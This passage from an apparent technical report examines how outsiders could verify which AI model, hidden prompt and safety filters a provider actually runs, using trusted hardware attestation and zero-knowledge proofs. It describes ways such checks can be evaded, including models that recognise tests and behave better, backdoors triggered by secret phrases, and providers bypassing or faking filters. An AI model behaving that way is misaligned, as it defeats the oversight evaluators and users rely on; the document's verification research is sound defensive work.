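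The GPU's attestation covers its identity, firmware and configuration but does not identify the model, so the software in the virtual machine must supply the hash of the weights. An Intel service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and combines the two results in one signed reply.

Customers can already rent such machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that Google Cloud made NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs generally available in its Confidential Space service in June 2026, while confidential machines with one type of Blackwell GPU were still in preview. Whether outsiders get evidence of which model is running on these machines depends on the software the customer installs.

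Trusted hardware slows computation much less than zero-knowledge proofs do, though measurements vary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on one server with B200 GPUs. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings, and by 30% to 40% with standard software that nobody had tuned for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so the 1% to 3% figure is probably close to the best an expert can achieve.

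*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 11.5% to 20.2% when many requests arrived at once, so a provider would need about 13% to 25% more GPU time for the same work. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

These results are fairly consistent because the GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed in confidential mode. The extra time goes into operations that involve the main processor and into encrypting data as it moves between chips. A large model does more arithmetic per transfer, so encryption slows it less. The larger model in the H100 test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is an exception because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token.

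### Models that need many machines

NVIDIA's design allows up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, the fast connection between them, but Hopper GPUs do not.

Eight B200 GPUs have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is plenty for a model with 400 billion weights. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A provider would have to spread such a model over several virtual machines and protect the network between them. Each machine would check the others' attestations before exchanging data with them. The verifier could then check just one machine, provided that machine's code refuses to work with any other whose attestation fails.

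Google already runs recent Gemini models on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in a system whose servers attest to one another before they exchange data, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). So it is possible to protect a model service that runs on many machines. It is still unclear how much this protection would slow down a multi-terabyte model on NVIDIA hardware, since Asad and Grunseid's figures come from a single server.

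### What the large companies' systems prove to outsiders

Private AI Compute supports AI features on Google's Pixel phones and is designed to keep users' data private. Most of the checking happens inside Google. The phone has a built-in public key for the service, and a protected store holds the matching private key. The store decrypts a request only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the program that coordinates tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

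*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. It concludes that Google's system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still defeat it, for example by having Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but these do not show which version of Gemini answered a request. In November 2025, Google was planning to let outside experts inspect the attestations.

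Apple gives outsiders more to examine. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending its private AI service from its own data centres to NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple promises to publish all the service's software as program files and let researchers test live machines. Its devices trust only software Apple has approved. NVIDIA said in June 2026 that the service was already using its GPUs, although Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

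It is hard to use Apple's Private Cloud Compute to find out which model is running. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild the published files from source code and have no interface for benchmarking the model. An attestation might show that the approved software is running, but nobody outside Apple could connect that software to independent test results.

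Anthropic has published only a design sketch, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written with the security company Pattern Labs. It proposes a small program called a loader, which runs in a TEE. The provider stores the weights in encrypted form, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation. The attestation assures the owner of the weights that the machine is safe, but it doesn't show the user that the right model is running. The same loader can run many models, so its measurement doesn't identify any of them. To prove which model ran, the loader would also have to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in a signed record for the user.

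That would be a small addition, but the version Anthropic was building has further gaps. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that leaves most of the serving software outside the protected area. The loader accepts any program with a valid signature from Anthropic's build system, so outsiders would have to trust that signature too. A different server turns the user's text into tokens, and the loader's attestation would not cover this step. Anthropic said it was too early to forecast what the work might lead to.

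Providers have a reason to adopt TEEs even if no regulator asks for evidence. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that the same protections that guard users' queries also guard the weights against theft. If providers adopt TEEs for this reason, attestations of model identity could be easier to introduce later, since the hardware would already be in place.

### Whom one has to trust

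While a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions and correct software, an attestation relies on several organisations and objects. If any one of them fails, a false statement can look valid.

| What one must trust | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A hidden function in the chip gives false measurements or leaks secrets | Apple requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components |
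| Signing keys | Someone who steals a key can sign statements about code that never ran | The maker withdraws the key's certificate, once it knows of the theft |
| Firmware | An old version with known flaws claims to be up to date | WhatsApp's app now reads the version from a certificate that AMD has signed |
| Cloud operator | On Amazon's Nitro machines, Amazon's own software measures the code | On some platforms, a second company can check the evidence |
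| Physical custody | The person holding the machine can tamper with it | Guards, tamper-detecting enclosures and a register of approved machines |
| Program in the TEE | A bug lets an attacker take over after the measurement | Public code and outside audits |

The problem in the last row is probably the most common in practice. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them high-severity, and attributed them to how Meta had built and deployed it, not to the basic idea of a TEE. Meta fully resolved 16, partly addressed four, and chose not to fix the remaining eight, all of which were minor.

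Physical attacks are harder to defend against. Trail of Bits mentions published physical attacks on AMD and Intel platforms, and both companies have responded to such research by saying that their products are not designed to resist these attacks. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantees.

These limits matter more for proofs of model identity than for privacy. TEEs were mainly meant to protect a customer from the company that runs the machine. An auditor who checks a model's identity has to consider that the provider might cheat, and the provider may own the data centre. A provider that rents machines from an independent cloud company would need that company's help, or a break-in, to tamper with the hardware. Google designs the TPUs, runs the data centres, trains Gemini and checks the attestations, so an outsider who distrusts Google gains little from the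 attestations.

### A domestic auditor and a rival state

A national regulator can add legal and physical safeguards to the technical ones. It can send inspectors to the data centre, seal the servers, question employees and punish a company that forges evidence. The chip maker may fall under the same legal system or that of an ally. A provider that substituted a cheaper model to save money would risk criminal charges and might also have to pay for a difficult hardware attack, which would probably cost more than the substitution saved.

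Two rival states have fewer of these options. Suppose the United States wanted to check which model a Chinese data centre was running, and both sides agreed to use American chips. The Chinese government would control the building and could spend years and a lot of money extracting a signing key from one chip. It might also suspect that the chips contained a hidden way to spy on the data centre. With Chinese chips, the Americans would have to trust a manufacturer that the Chinese government could order to sign false statements.

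*AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that if a state controls the data centre, attestations from the hardware inside it are likely to be insufficient on their own. Participants discussed adding measurements from outside the machines, such as power consumption, which are less precise but in some ways harder to fake.

### Combining hardware with other checks

One way to rely less on hardware is to send the user an attestation with every response and later check a random sample of responses with zero-knowledge proofs. The attestations cover every response if the hardware is sound, and the proofs can still expose large-scale cheating if someone has stolen a signing key.

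If 1% of a service's responses carried forged attestations, checking proofs for 100 randomly chosen responses a day would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one forgery within a week, though a few targeted forgeries would probably go undetected.

The attestation and the proof must refer to the same computation, so the provider would need either to run the integer version in the TEE or to use proofs that allow for rounding, as Song's system does. They must also refer to the same weights. At startup, the attested program could compute both the ordinary hash and the commitment that the proof system needs, and report both together.

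Another combination leaves the GPU outside the trusted area. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation for the attention step, and a program in a TEE on another processor checks each result before using it. The TEE keeps the random numbers for these checks secret, so the GPU's operator cannot prepare false results that would pass. One therefore does not have to trust the GPU's maker. The system does not hide the weights from the GPU, but this does not matter to a closed provider that uses its own GPUs, because it already has the weights. The method requires a lot of traffic between the two processors, and the design is mainly meant to reduce it.

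If an auditor uses a TEE only to recompute a random sample of responses, one protected machine may be enough, and the rest of the service can stay almost unchanged. One machine is much easier to guard than thousands, and two parties that distrust each other could keep it in a locked room that neither can enter alone.

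## Can a proof show that the safety filters ran?

A proof that the main model produced an output covers only some of the provider's safeguards. A provider can train refusals into the weights, add a hidden system prompt, check text with separate classifiers and watch accounts for suspicious activity. Each of these needs different evidence. Researchers have produced proofs for several of these components, but nobody seems to have produced one that covers both a language model and its safety filter.

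### Refusals and hidden instructions

Refusal training changes the weights, so a proof of the main model already covers it, but how well the model refuses has to be tested. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to test a closed model. The provider first commits to the trained weights, the auditor then picks the questions, and the provider proves the result without revealing the weights. Because the commitment comes first, the provider can't swap in a better-behaved model after seeing the questions.

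A model with the right weights can still behave differently than its training suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* draws this lesson from Anthropic's original plan to covertly weaken Fable 5 for some requests. A company could train a model to be honest, then make it less honest whenever a classifier detects a sensitive question. It could also limit the change to members of one political party, or to one person, and quickly withdraw it. Forethought therefore wants companies to publish standards for the whole system, not just the model.

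A full proof of inference would rule out some of these changes. The public architecture fixes every operation, so a provider that added a steering vector or a file of fine-tuning changes could not produce a valid proof. Checking random parts of the computation gives less protection. A steering vector added at one layer probably makes only a small share of the computation wrong, and Song's FlashProve-Next tolerates any share below half by default.

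A provider could also change the model's behaviour through the hidden system prompt while running the right weights, so it has to commit to the prompt as well. In FlashProve-Next, the commitment covers the hidden prompts, the templates that combine them with the user's text, and the setting for how long the model should reason. Each proof shows that the provider built the model's input from these committed parts. Song checks this exactly instead of by sampling, so even a one-word change would make the proof fail. In a test with a tampered system prompt, the verifier rejected the response.

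The proof doesn't reveal the prompt's length, because the provider pads the prompt to a fixed size before committing to it. Opening the hidden settings adds 300,000 to 400,000 numbers to the proof, which is less than 0.03% of the 1.47 billion it contains for the smallest test model. The model still has to process the prompt, and proving this takes as much computation as it would for any other text of the same length.

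Providers change their prompts far more often than their weights, so Song's design keeps the two in separate parts of the commitment. A new prompt changes the published identifier, so customers can see that something changed but not what. To judge the prompt, an auditor would have to read it in confidence, as with secret serving software.

### Accounts and human reviewers

A proof of one inference can't show whether the provider has watched an account for suspicious activity over several weeks. The provider could commit to a risk level for each account and prove that a filter used it, for example by applying a stricter threshold to high-risk accounts. But that proof wouldn't show that the risk level was correctly calculated. To show that, the provider would have to extend the proof to every earlier request that contributed to the level and to the rule for combining them.

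Song's system links the turns of a single conversation. Each response comes with a hash that also covers the previous turn, so the proof for the fifth answer depends on the first four. This would let an auditor check a filter that reads the whole conversation, but it would not help against someone who spreads a dangerous project over several accounts.

A proof can't cover human review because the review isn't a calculation. A reviewer can sign a decision with a digital key, but the signature doesn't show whether the reviewer read the material.

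### One statement for the model and the filter

A separate classifier needs its own commitment and a proof that it ran on the same text the user received. Otherwise a provider could run the right filter on a harmless sentence and attach the result to a dangerous answer.

Suppose a user sends the request x, and the model, with weights W and hidden system prompt s, writes a draft t. The filter has weights V and computes a risk score g(V, x, t). If the score is below a threshold τ, the provider releases the draft. Otherwise it sends a fixed refusal r. The user receives the answer y. The provider then proves that it knows W, s, V, τ and t for which all of the following hold:

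1. W, s, V and τ match the published commitments.
2. The committed model produced the draft from the request: t = f(W, s, x).
3. The committed filter made a decision d on the request and the draft: d = 1 if g(V, x, t) < τ, and d = 0 otherwise.
4. The released answer follows the decision: y = t if d = 1, and y = r if d = 0.

As in any proof of inference, the statement also has to fix the seed for the random draws.

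The third and fourth conditions need very little extra computation beyond running the filter. If the score is 310 and the threshold is 500, the prover uses a range proof to show that 500 − 310 − 1 = 189 is not negative. For the released answer, every token has to satisfy

y<sub>i</sub> = d · t<sub>i</sub> + (1 − d) · r<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the token at some position is number 41 in the draft and number 7 in the refusal. The released token is 41d + 7(1 − d), so d = 1 gives 41 and d = 0 gives 7. The proof must also include the constraint d · (1 − d) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Without it, a provider could set d = 2 and release token 75, which appears in neither text.

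Proving this statement protects users because a provider can't skip the filter and still produce a valid proof for an answer the filter would have blocked. The provider also can't refuse to answer a question and blame a filter that passed the draft.

The proof shows what the committed filter decides about this text, not that the filter ran before the user saw the answer. A provider could send every answer unfiltered and run the filter later, when it makes the proofs. This would make no difference to the user if the answer was harmless, but the proof for a dangerous answer would fail only after the user had read it.

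The filter also needs a more complete proof than the main model does, because a single wrong number at the end of the filter's computation is enough to turn "block" into "pass". Checks on random parts of the computation would usually miss that error, though they are good at catching a provider that saves money by replacing most of a computation.

Rounding is less of a problem for a filter than for a language model, because it can change the filter's decision only when the score is very close to the threshold. A provider could avoid those cases too by using the integer version of the filter in its live service, which would be a much smaller change than switching the main model to integer arithmetic.

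Real services can do more than answer or refuse a request. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. In that case, the released answer has to come from a second committed model, and the provider has to prove that model's inference too.

A filter may also block a request before the main model runs. FlashProve-Next accepts an empty answer if a public code indicates that an external classifier blocked the request. The first version doesn't prove the classifier's decision, so a provider could use the code to refuse any request. Song suggests giving the classifier its own commitment, which would allow a separate proof of its decision.

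### What stays secret

A blocked draft has to stay secret because it may contain the instructions the filter is meant to block. The draft is therefore in the secret part of the combined statement, and someone who checks the proof of a refusal learns only that the committed model produced a draft and that the committed filter rejected it.

The threshold stays secret too, because the filter's commitment includes it without revealing it, and the proof reveals the decision but not the score. Users can still learn something about the threshold by sending many versions of a question and noting which ones get an answer. They can do this without any proofs, so the proofs don't make the problem worse.

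The size and timing of a proof could reveal more. A draft of 50 tokens takes less time to prove than one of 2,000, so a quick proof of a refusal would suggest a short draft. Song avoids this by putting every proof in a file of the same size and releasing it at a fixed time. To also hide whether a request reached the main model, a provider would have to prove a dummy computation for each request that an input filter stopped, which would take more computation than disclosing which filter acted.

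### Filters that act during streaming

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to check the text several times, for example after every 100 tokens. The fourth condition then requires the released answer to be the draft up to the point where the filter stopped it, or the whole draft if every check passed.

The committed rules must also specify whether the service holds back each batch of 100 tokens until the filter has passed it. Holding batches back makes the user wait slightly longer but ensures they never see a rejected one. Without this delay, up to 100 tokens of rejected text reach the user, and the proof can still be valid because the service followed its rules.

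More frequent checks don't have to make the proof much slower. In a filter built like a chat model, the score at each position depends only on the text before it, so one pass over the finished text gives the scores for all the checks. Some classifiers read text in both directions, so later words change the scores of earlier ones, and the prover has to repeat the computation for every check. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with ten checks, it would process 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens instead of 1,000, and read the prompt ten times.

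An answer can also stop early because the user cancelled it. In Song's system, the user then reports how many tokens arrived and sends a hash of them, and the provider proves only those tokens. If a filter stopped the answer, the proof would also have to include the filter's decision at that point. Otherwise a provider could cut off an embarrassing answer and claim that the filter stopped it.

### An estimate of the added cost

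Nobody has published a measurement for the combined proof, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the computation needed for proving grows in proportion to the number of active weights. FlashProve's test model uses about 17 billion weights per token. A classifier with 8 billion weights that reads the same text once would add 8/17, or about 47%, to the computation needed to prove the model's output.

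For a request of 1,024 tokens in a batch of 24, the filter would add about 4.4 GPU-seconds to FlashProve's 9.3. At $3 per GPU-hour, proving a million tokens would cost about $11.20 instead of $7.60.

The result depends heavily on the filter's size and how much text it reads. All figures in this table are estimates based on the same assumption.

| Filter | Added proving cost |
|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, reads the prompt and the answer | 47% |
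| The same filter plus an input filter of equal size, with a prompt as long as the answer | 71% |
| 1 billion weights, reads the prompt and the answer | 6% |
| 8 billion weights, reads only a 300-token answer that follows 20,000 tokens of prompt and hidden reasoning | 0.7% |
| Probe with 5,000 weights | Less than 0.001% |

A probe adds so little because the proof already contains the internal activity that the probe reads. The provider would only have to commit to the probe's weights and prove one more small multiplication per token.

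The estimate may be too low for a filter with a separate proof. Much of FlashProve's work is done once for all the requests in a batch, and a second proof system might have to repeat it. Many classifiers also read a list of rules along with the text, which makes their input longer.

### The closest existing proof

There is no known zero-knowledge proof of a deployed safety classifier. The nearest equivalent is a proof for reward models, which score how good a response to a prompt is and are mostly used to train other models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves such scores for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and mentions content moderation as one use. A reward model returns one number for a prompt and response, so adding a threshold would turn it into a simple filter.

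Their system took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce a proof for texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check one. The slowest proof took about 3.5 times as long as FlashProve takes for a single request to a model with 400 billion weights. The 47% estimate is therefore realistic only if the filter's proof system is as efficient as FlashProve.

The experiments also show why a proof has to be tied to its request. Liao and colleagues took an ordinary proof of inference and changed the information attached to it, such as the request or model version it was for. The proof remained valid after each of the six types of change. The verifier in their own system also checks this information, and it rejected every altered version.

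In 93.5% to 99% of cases, the proved models agreed with the originals about which of two responses was better. That may be good enough for ranking responses, but an auditor would have to measure a safety filter's error rate on the integer version.

Two gaps would matter for a closed provider. The proof starts after the system has turned the text into numbers, so it doesn't rule out that the provider scored a different text from the one named in the record. A safety filter needs a proof that rules this out, which is harder to give when the filter and the main model split text into tokens differently. The auditor also sees some information about the weights, although the public does not.

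The main parts of the combined statement can be proved separately. FlashProve can prove the output of a large model, Song can prove the use of a hidden prompt with a small one, and Liao and colleagues can prove a score for a prompt and a response. No proof yet shows that the model and the filter handled the same text and that the released answer followed from the filter's decision.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

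Trusted hardware can already enforce this link between the filter and the answer. Jin and colleagues built the Proof-of-Guardrail system for developers who offer AI agents to the public. These developers want to keep their agents' instructions secret but let users confirm that a well-known public filter (a "guardrail") checks what the agents do.

The filter is part of a public wrapper program, which the TEE loads and measures first. The wrapper then loads the private agent as data. Every message to the agent and every reply passes through the wrapper, which can also check the agent's tool calls. The measurement covers the wrapper, including the filter's code, but not the agent, so the developer can revise the agent without changing the measurement. The attested wrapper can withhold a reply until the filter approves it, which a later zero-knowledge proof cannot do.

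The group tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on one of Amazon's Nitro machines. The two filters were Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. In a demonstration on Telegram, users could ask the agent for an attestation in the chat.

| Task | Average time without a TEE | Average time with a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
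| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Writing a reply in the safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Writing a reply in the factual test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Encryption and the extra steps for network traffic in and out of the TEE cause the delay. The times varied a lot between replies, so the percentages are approximate.

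The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine that would otherwise be enough for the agent. A larger machine is needed because the TEE has to keep the filter's entire software in memory, including an operating system kernel. The difference is about $130 a month, which may matter to a hobbyist but hardly to a company that rents GPUs for several dollars an hour.

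Llama Guard, like the agent's model, ran on an external service. The attestation therefore covered the code that called the filter and acted on its result, but not the filter's weights.

The filters also made many mistakes. Llama Guard missed almost half of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but rejected 39% of the true ones.

A dishonest developer can exploit such mistakes. Since the filter is public, the developer can test harmful replies on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid attestation. Keeping the filter secret would make it harder for users to find these weaknesses, but a closed provider could still evade its own filter.

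The private agent might also bypass the filter from inside the TEE if it can run commands there. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to text instructions, which the wrapper never executes as code.

Because of these weaknesses, Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. They recommend that users insist on filters that experts consider best practice, although researchers have yet to agree on which filters qualify.

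### Agents and their tools

Agents give a provider more opportunities to interfere. An agent alternates between asking a model what to do next and using tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. Even if the right model makes every decision, a provider could influence the agent's next step by faking a search result.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines several parts into a single proof for the whole record of an agent's run. The main part covers the model, from turning tokens into numbers to choosing the next token. If the agent used text from a website, a method called zkTLS shows that the text came from a particular server over an encrypted connection, though the proof can't show that the text is true. For other tools, a zkVM, a proof system for ordinary programs, can show that the tool's program produced the result.

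Like FlashProve, zkAgent processes the finished text in one pass. With GPT-2 and a 512-token record, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or just under three and a half minutes. This was 767 times as fast as zkGPT, and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds instead of 73 minutes. For a real run of a coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds.

A safety filter could in principle be one more tool in such a proof, but a zkVM would be practical only for a very simple filter. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as the program they prove. Proving a rule that takes 10 microseconds to apply would then take 1 to 10 seconds. Proving a classifier that takes a tenth of a second to run would take about 3 to 28 hours, so a classifier requires a proof system designed for neural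 networks.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes using different kinds of evidence for different parts of an agent. A document describes the agent's configuration and the proof methods required for verification. These can include hardware attestations, zero-knowledge proofs and notarised records of encrypted connections. Notarised records suit an agent that uses a commercial model over the internet. They can show that an answer came from the provider's server, but the user still has to trust the provider about which model wrote it.

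Companies already sell zero-knowledge checks of agents' actions, but these apply written rules instead of a classifier. ICME Labs, the company behind Jolt Atlas, sells one called PreFlight, which translates a policy into formal logic. A solver then decides whether a proposed action satisfies every rule, and the service returns the decision with a proof of the check, according to PolicyLayer's *check_action*. PreFlight's makers say on Product Hunt that each check costs $0.10, that verification takes less than a second, and that the policy stays private.

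HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a Solv Labs payment system that uses PreFlight to check an agent's payment before it goes through. The check has to come first because the payment can't be reversed if a proof fails a few minutes later. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), still a draft, proposes a common format for such decisions on the Ethereum blockchain. A proof would show that an action complied with a committed policy without revealing the policy.

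Proving that an action satisfied a few rules is much easier than proving what a classifier output for a long conversation. The largest language model in Jolt Atlas's published benchmarks is GPT-2, which has 125 million weights, 1/64 as many as the version of Llama Guard 3 that Jin and colleagues used.

Proofs of this kind also cover less of the system. *AgentProof*, a small demonstration on GitHub, proves that a log of an agent's actions complied with a hidden policy, but according to its documentation, it does not prove the model's identity or the contents of the prompt. A solver also checks only the values it receives, so if a payment of $5,000 is entered as $50, the solver will approve the wrong amount even though it is working correctly.

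## What does a valid proof leave open?

A valid proof of inference ties an answer to a commitment, which can be as short as 64 characters. The commitment contains no information about the model's name, abilities or safety test results. If a provider committed to a small, untested model and sold it under its flagship's name, every proof would still be valid. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof also does not establish that a model does as much computation as its declared size suggests.

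A proof may also cover less of the answer than a customer expects. FlashProve's optional check of every reply token uses a looser criterion than its default check of a single token, according to *Sable*. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. If the model wrote "Take two tablets, but not if you are pregnant", the provider could deliver only "Take two tablets" with a valid proof.

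Song's FlashProve-Next does check the random draws, but the provider supplies one of the numbers that determine them, so it can still try several seeds. Song places this outside the guarantee. A provider could also skip the least important comparisons in the attention step, because their effect is smaller than that of ordinary rounding. In a test on a model with 4 billion weights, this saved 12% to 15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. These figures are upper bounds, since the test assumed the provider knew in advance which comparisons it could skip.

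### Linking test results to the deployed model

Safety tests are good evidence about a service only if the service runs the model that was tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a lot of interest in using proofs to show this.

The procedure could look like this:

1. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompt and the filters.
2. The evaluator sends test questions, and the provider returns a proof with each answer.
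3. The evaluator publishes the results together with the commitment.
4. Users check the proofs of their own answers against the commitment in the evaluator's report.

Without the proofs in step 2, the provider could answer the test questions with a more cautious model than the one it committed to. These proofs are affordable because a test involves far fewer answers than a public service. At FlashProve's 9.3 GPU-seconds per request, proving the answers to 10,000 questions would take about 26 hours on one H100 and cost about $78. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger obstacle than cost, because it rules out tests in which an AI agent works on a task for hours.

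A FlashProve commitment covers only about 16 million requests. If the service proved a million answers a day, the commitment in the evaluator's report would be out of date in just over two weeks. At 300 answers a day, it would last more than a century. *Sable* uses a commitment that has no limit on requests, but its proofs leak information about the weights.

If the proofs cover an integer version of the model, the evaluator also has to test that version. The first-choice token in FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each position in a 50-token answer had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about 3% of such answers would match completely. For *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B, the first choices differed at 13.7% of positions, and perplexity was 8.3% higher. That is a much larger loss than Wang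 measured for NanoZK's lookup tables on a small model.

A model can word its answers differently without being less capable. *Sable*'s integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on the MMLU exam and within 1.7 on a set of school mathematics problems. But neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which can depend on the first few tokens of its answer.

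A provider could also use the same weights but allow 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning during the tests and only 500 in everyday use, so the commitment has to include the reasoning limit, as Song's does.

### Proving a test score

A provider can prove the model's score, as in *zkLLMPoT*, instead of proving each answer and leaving the scoring to the evaluator. The auditor first decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The provider then commits to the weights, and the auditor picks the test texts only after that.

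The standard score measures how surprising the model finds each text:

L = −Σ m<sub>i</sub> · log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>).

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to token x<sub>i</sub> given the tokens before it, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 for tokens that count towards the score and 0 for the rest. For a safety test, the auditor could write dangerous requests followed by refusals and count only the tokens of the refusals. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 to the tokens of a three-token refusal, the score is 0.38. This means the model would write exactly this refusal about 68% of the time.

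The score doesn't show what the model does in the other 32%. It might refuse in different words or help with the request. To find out, the auditor would have to judge answers the model writes itself, which requires a proof of the generated text.

The same method can measure other properties. The difference between a model's scores on two sets of texts can indicate whether it treats two groups of people differently. An unusually low score on a private document suggests that the model was trained on it.

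Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. Even at 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider sees the test texts as soon as the auditor sends them. By then it can't change the committed weights, but it can train its next model on those texts, so the auditor needs new texts each time.

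Attestable Audits, a prototype from 2025, avoids this problem by running the tests inside a TEE. The evaluator supplies the questions, the provider supplies the weights, and neither sees the other's data. The TEE attests to the result, and users can later check that they are dealing with the model that passed. The prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model. The questions stay secret only as long as the hardware is secure, and a provider that owns the machine has the opportunity and a motive to attack it.

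### What good test results can miss

A proof that a model scored 98% on a safety test is only useful if the test is good, and a valid proof does not correct flaws in the test. The questions may be too easy, or they may cover bioweapons but not cyberattacks. The program that grades the answers may count a polite but harmful answer as a refusal.

Even a good test can miss rare failures, just as spot-checks can miss rare substitutions. A model that passes 1,000 randomly chosen questions could still fail on almost 0.3% of requests. But test questions are rarely a random sample of real requests, and attackers look for the requests that evaluators didn't try.

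A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. A proof can show that the weights, hidden prompt and settings are the same in the test and in the service, which means the model gives the same probabilities for the same input. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the input, such as an artificial scenario or a question from a famous benchmark. Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise by using realistic requests and sending them from ordinary accounts.

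Testing the committed model doesn't help if someone has trained it to misbehave only after a secret phrase. If the phrase is five random words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possibilities, so a test would almost certainly never include it. The commitment would still be useful after an incident. If a court gave investigators access to the weights, they could confirm that those weights produced the harmful answer and study them directly.

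### Answers without a proof

Each proof covers one response, so valid proofs do not reveal whether a provider sent other responses without proofs. They also do not reveal whether it runs a second endpoint for selected customers or lets its own staff use a stronger model with fewer safeguards.

A proof of inference doesn't show where the computation ran either. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that followed the committed rules, whichever GPU performed it. Valid proofs from one data centre therefore don't show what happens in another.

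A complete log would close part of this gap. It could use the same daily Merkle tree as the spot-checks, with a signed receipt for each customer. A customer whose answer is missing from the tree could then publish the receipt as evidence. Only a few customers would need to check. If 1% of customers check and the provider leaves out answers to 500 different customers, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one customer notices.

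A log of this kind relies on recipients to complain. An employee using a secret internal model has no reason to do so, and neither does a customer who has paid for unfiltered access. To find such uses, inspectors would need some control over the data centre's network. For example, all outgoing traffic could pass through a device that stores a hash of it, and the provider would have to match a random sample of this traffic to answers in the log. Storage would hardly be a problem, since the text of a million requests of 1,024 tokens takes only about 4 gigabytes. But the traffic is normally encrypted, so the provider would have to decrypt the sampled parts for the inspectors.

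Controlling outgoing traffic still wouldn't reveal AI agents that write code or run experiments inside the data centre. To detect them, inspectors would have to account for the computing time. A thousand GPUs provide 24,000 GPU-hours a day. If the logged answers used 15,000 of these and declared training runs used another 6,000, the provider has to explain the remaining 3,000. This calculation needs a reliable estimate of the computing time per answer, because a provider that exaggerates it can hide other work. It also works only for data centres that the inspectors know about.

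### Errors in the proof system

A false statement can also pass because the proof system contains an error. FlashProve shows how developers try to prevent this and how much people still have to check. Claude did much of the work, including writing and reviewing code. Constantin reports that the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. According to 杨, Lean proofs make up about 95% of the published repository, or nearly 400 megabytes.

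Someone has to read the definitions and final theorems, though not the whole Lean proof, because Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses the intended claim. For example, a theorem might establish that some set of weights produces the answer whenever the verifier accepts, but omit the condition that these weights match the commitment. Lean would accept a correct proof of this theorem even though the theorem would be useless.

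Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Someone has to go through the Lean statements by hand to find out, and the team has published an interactive tool to help.

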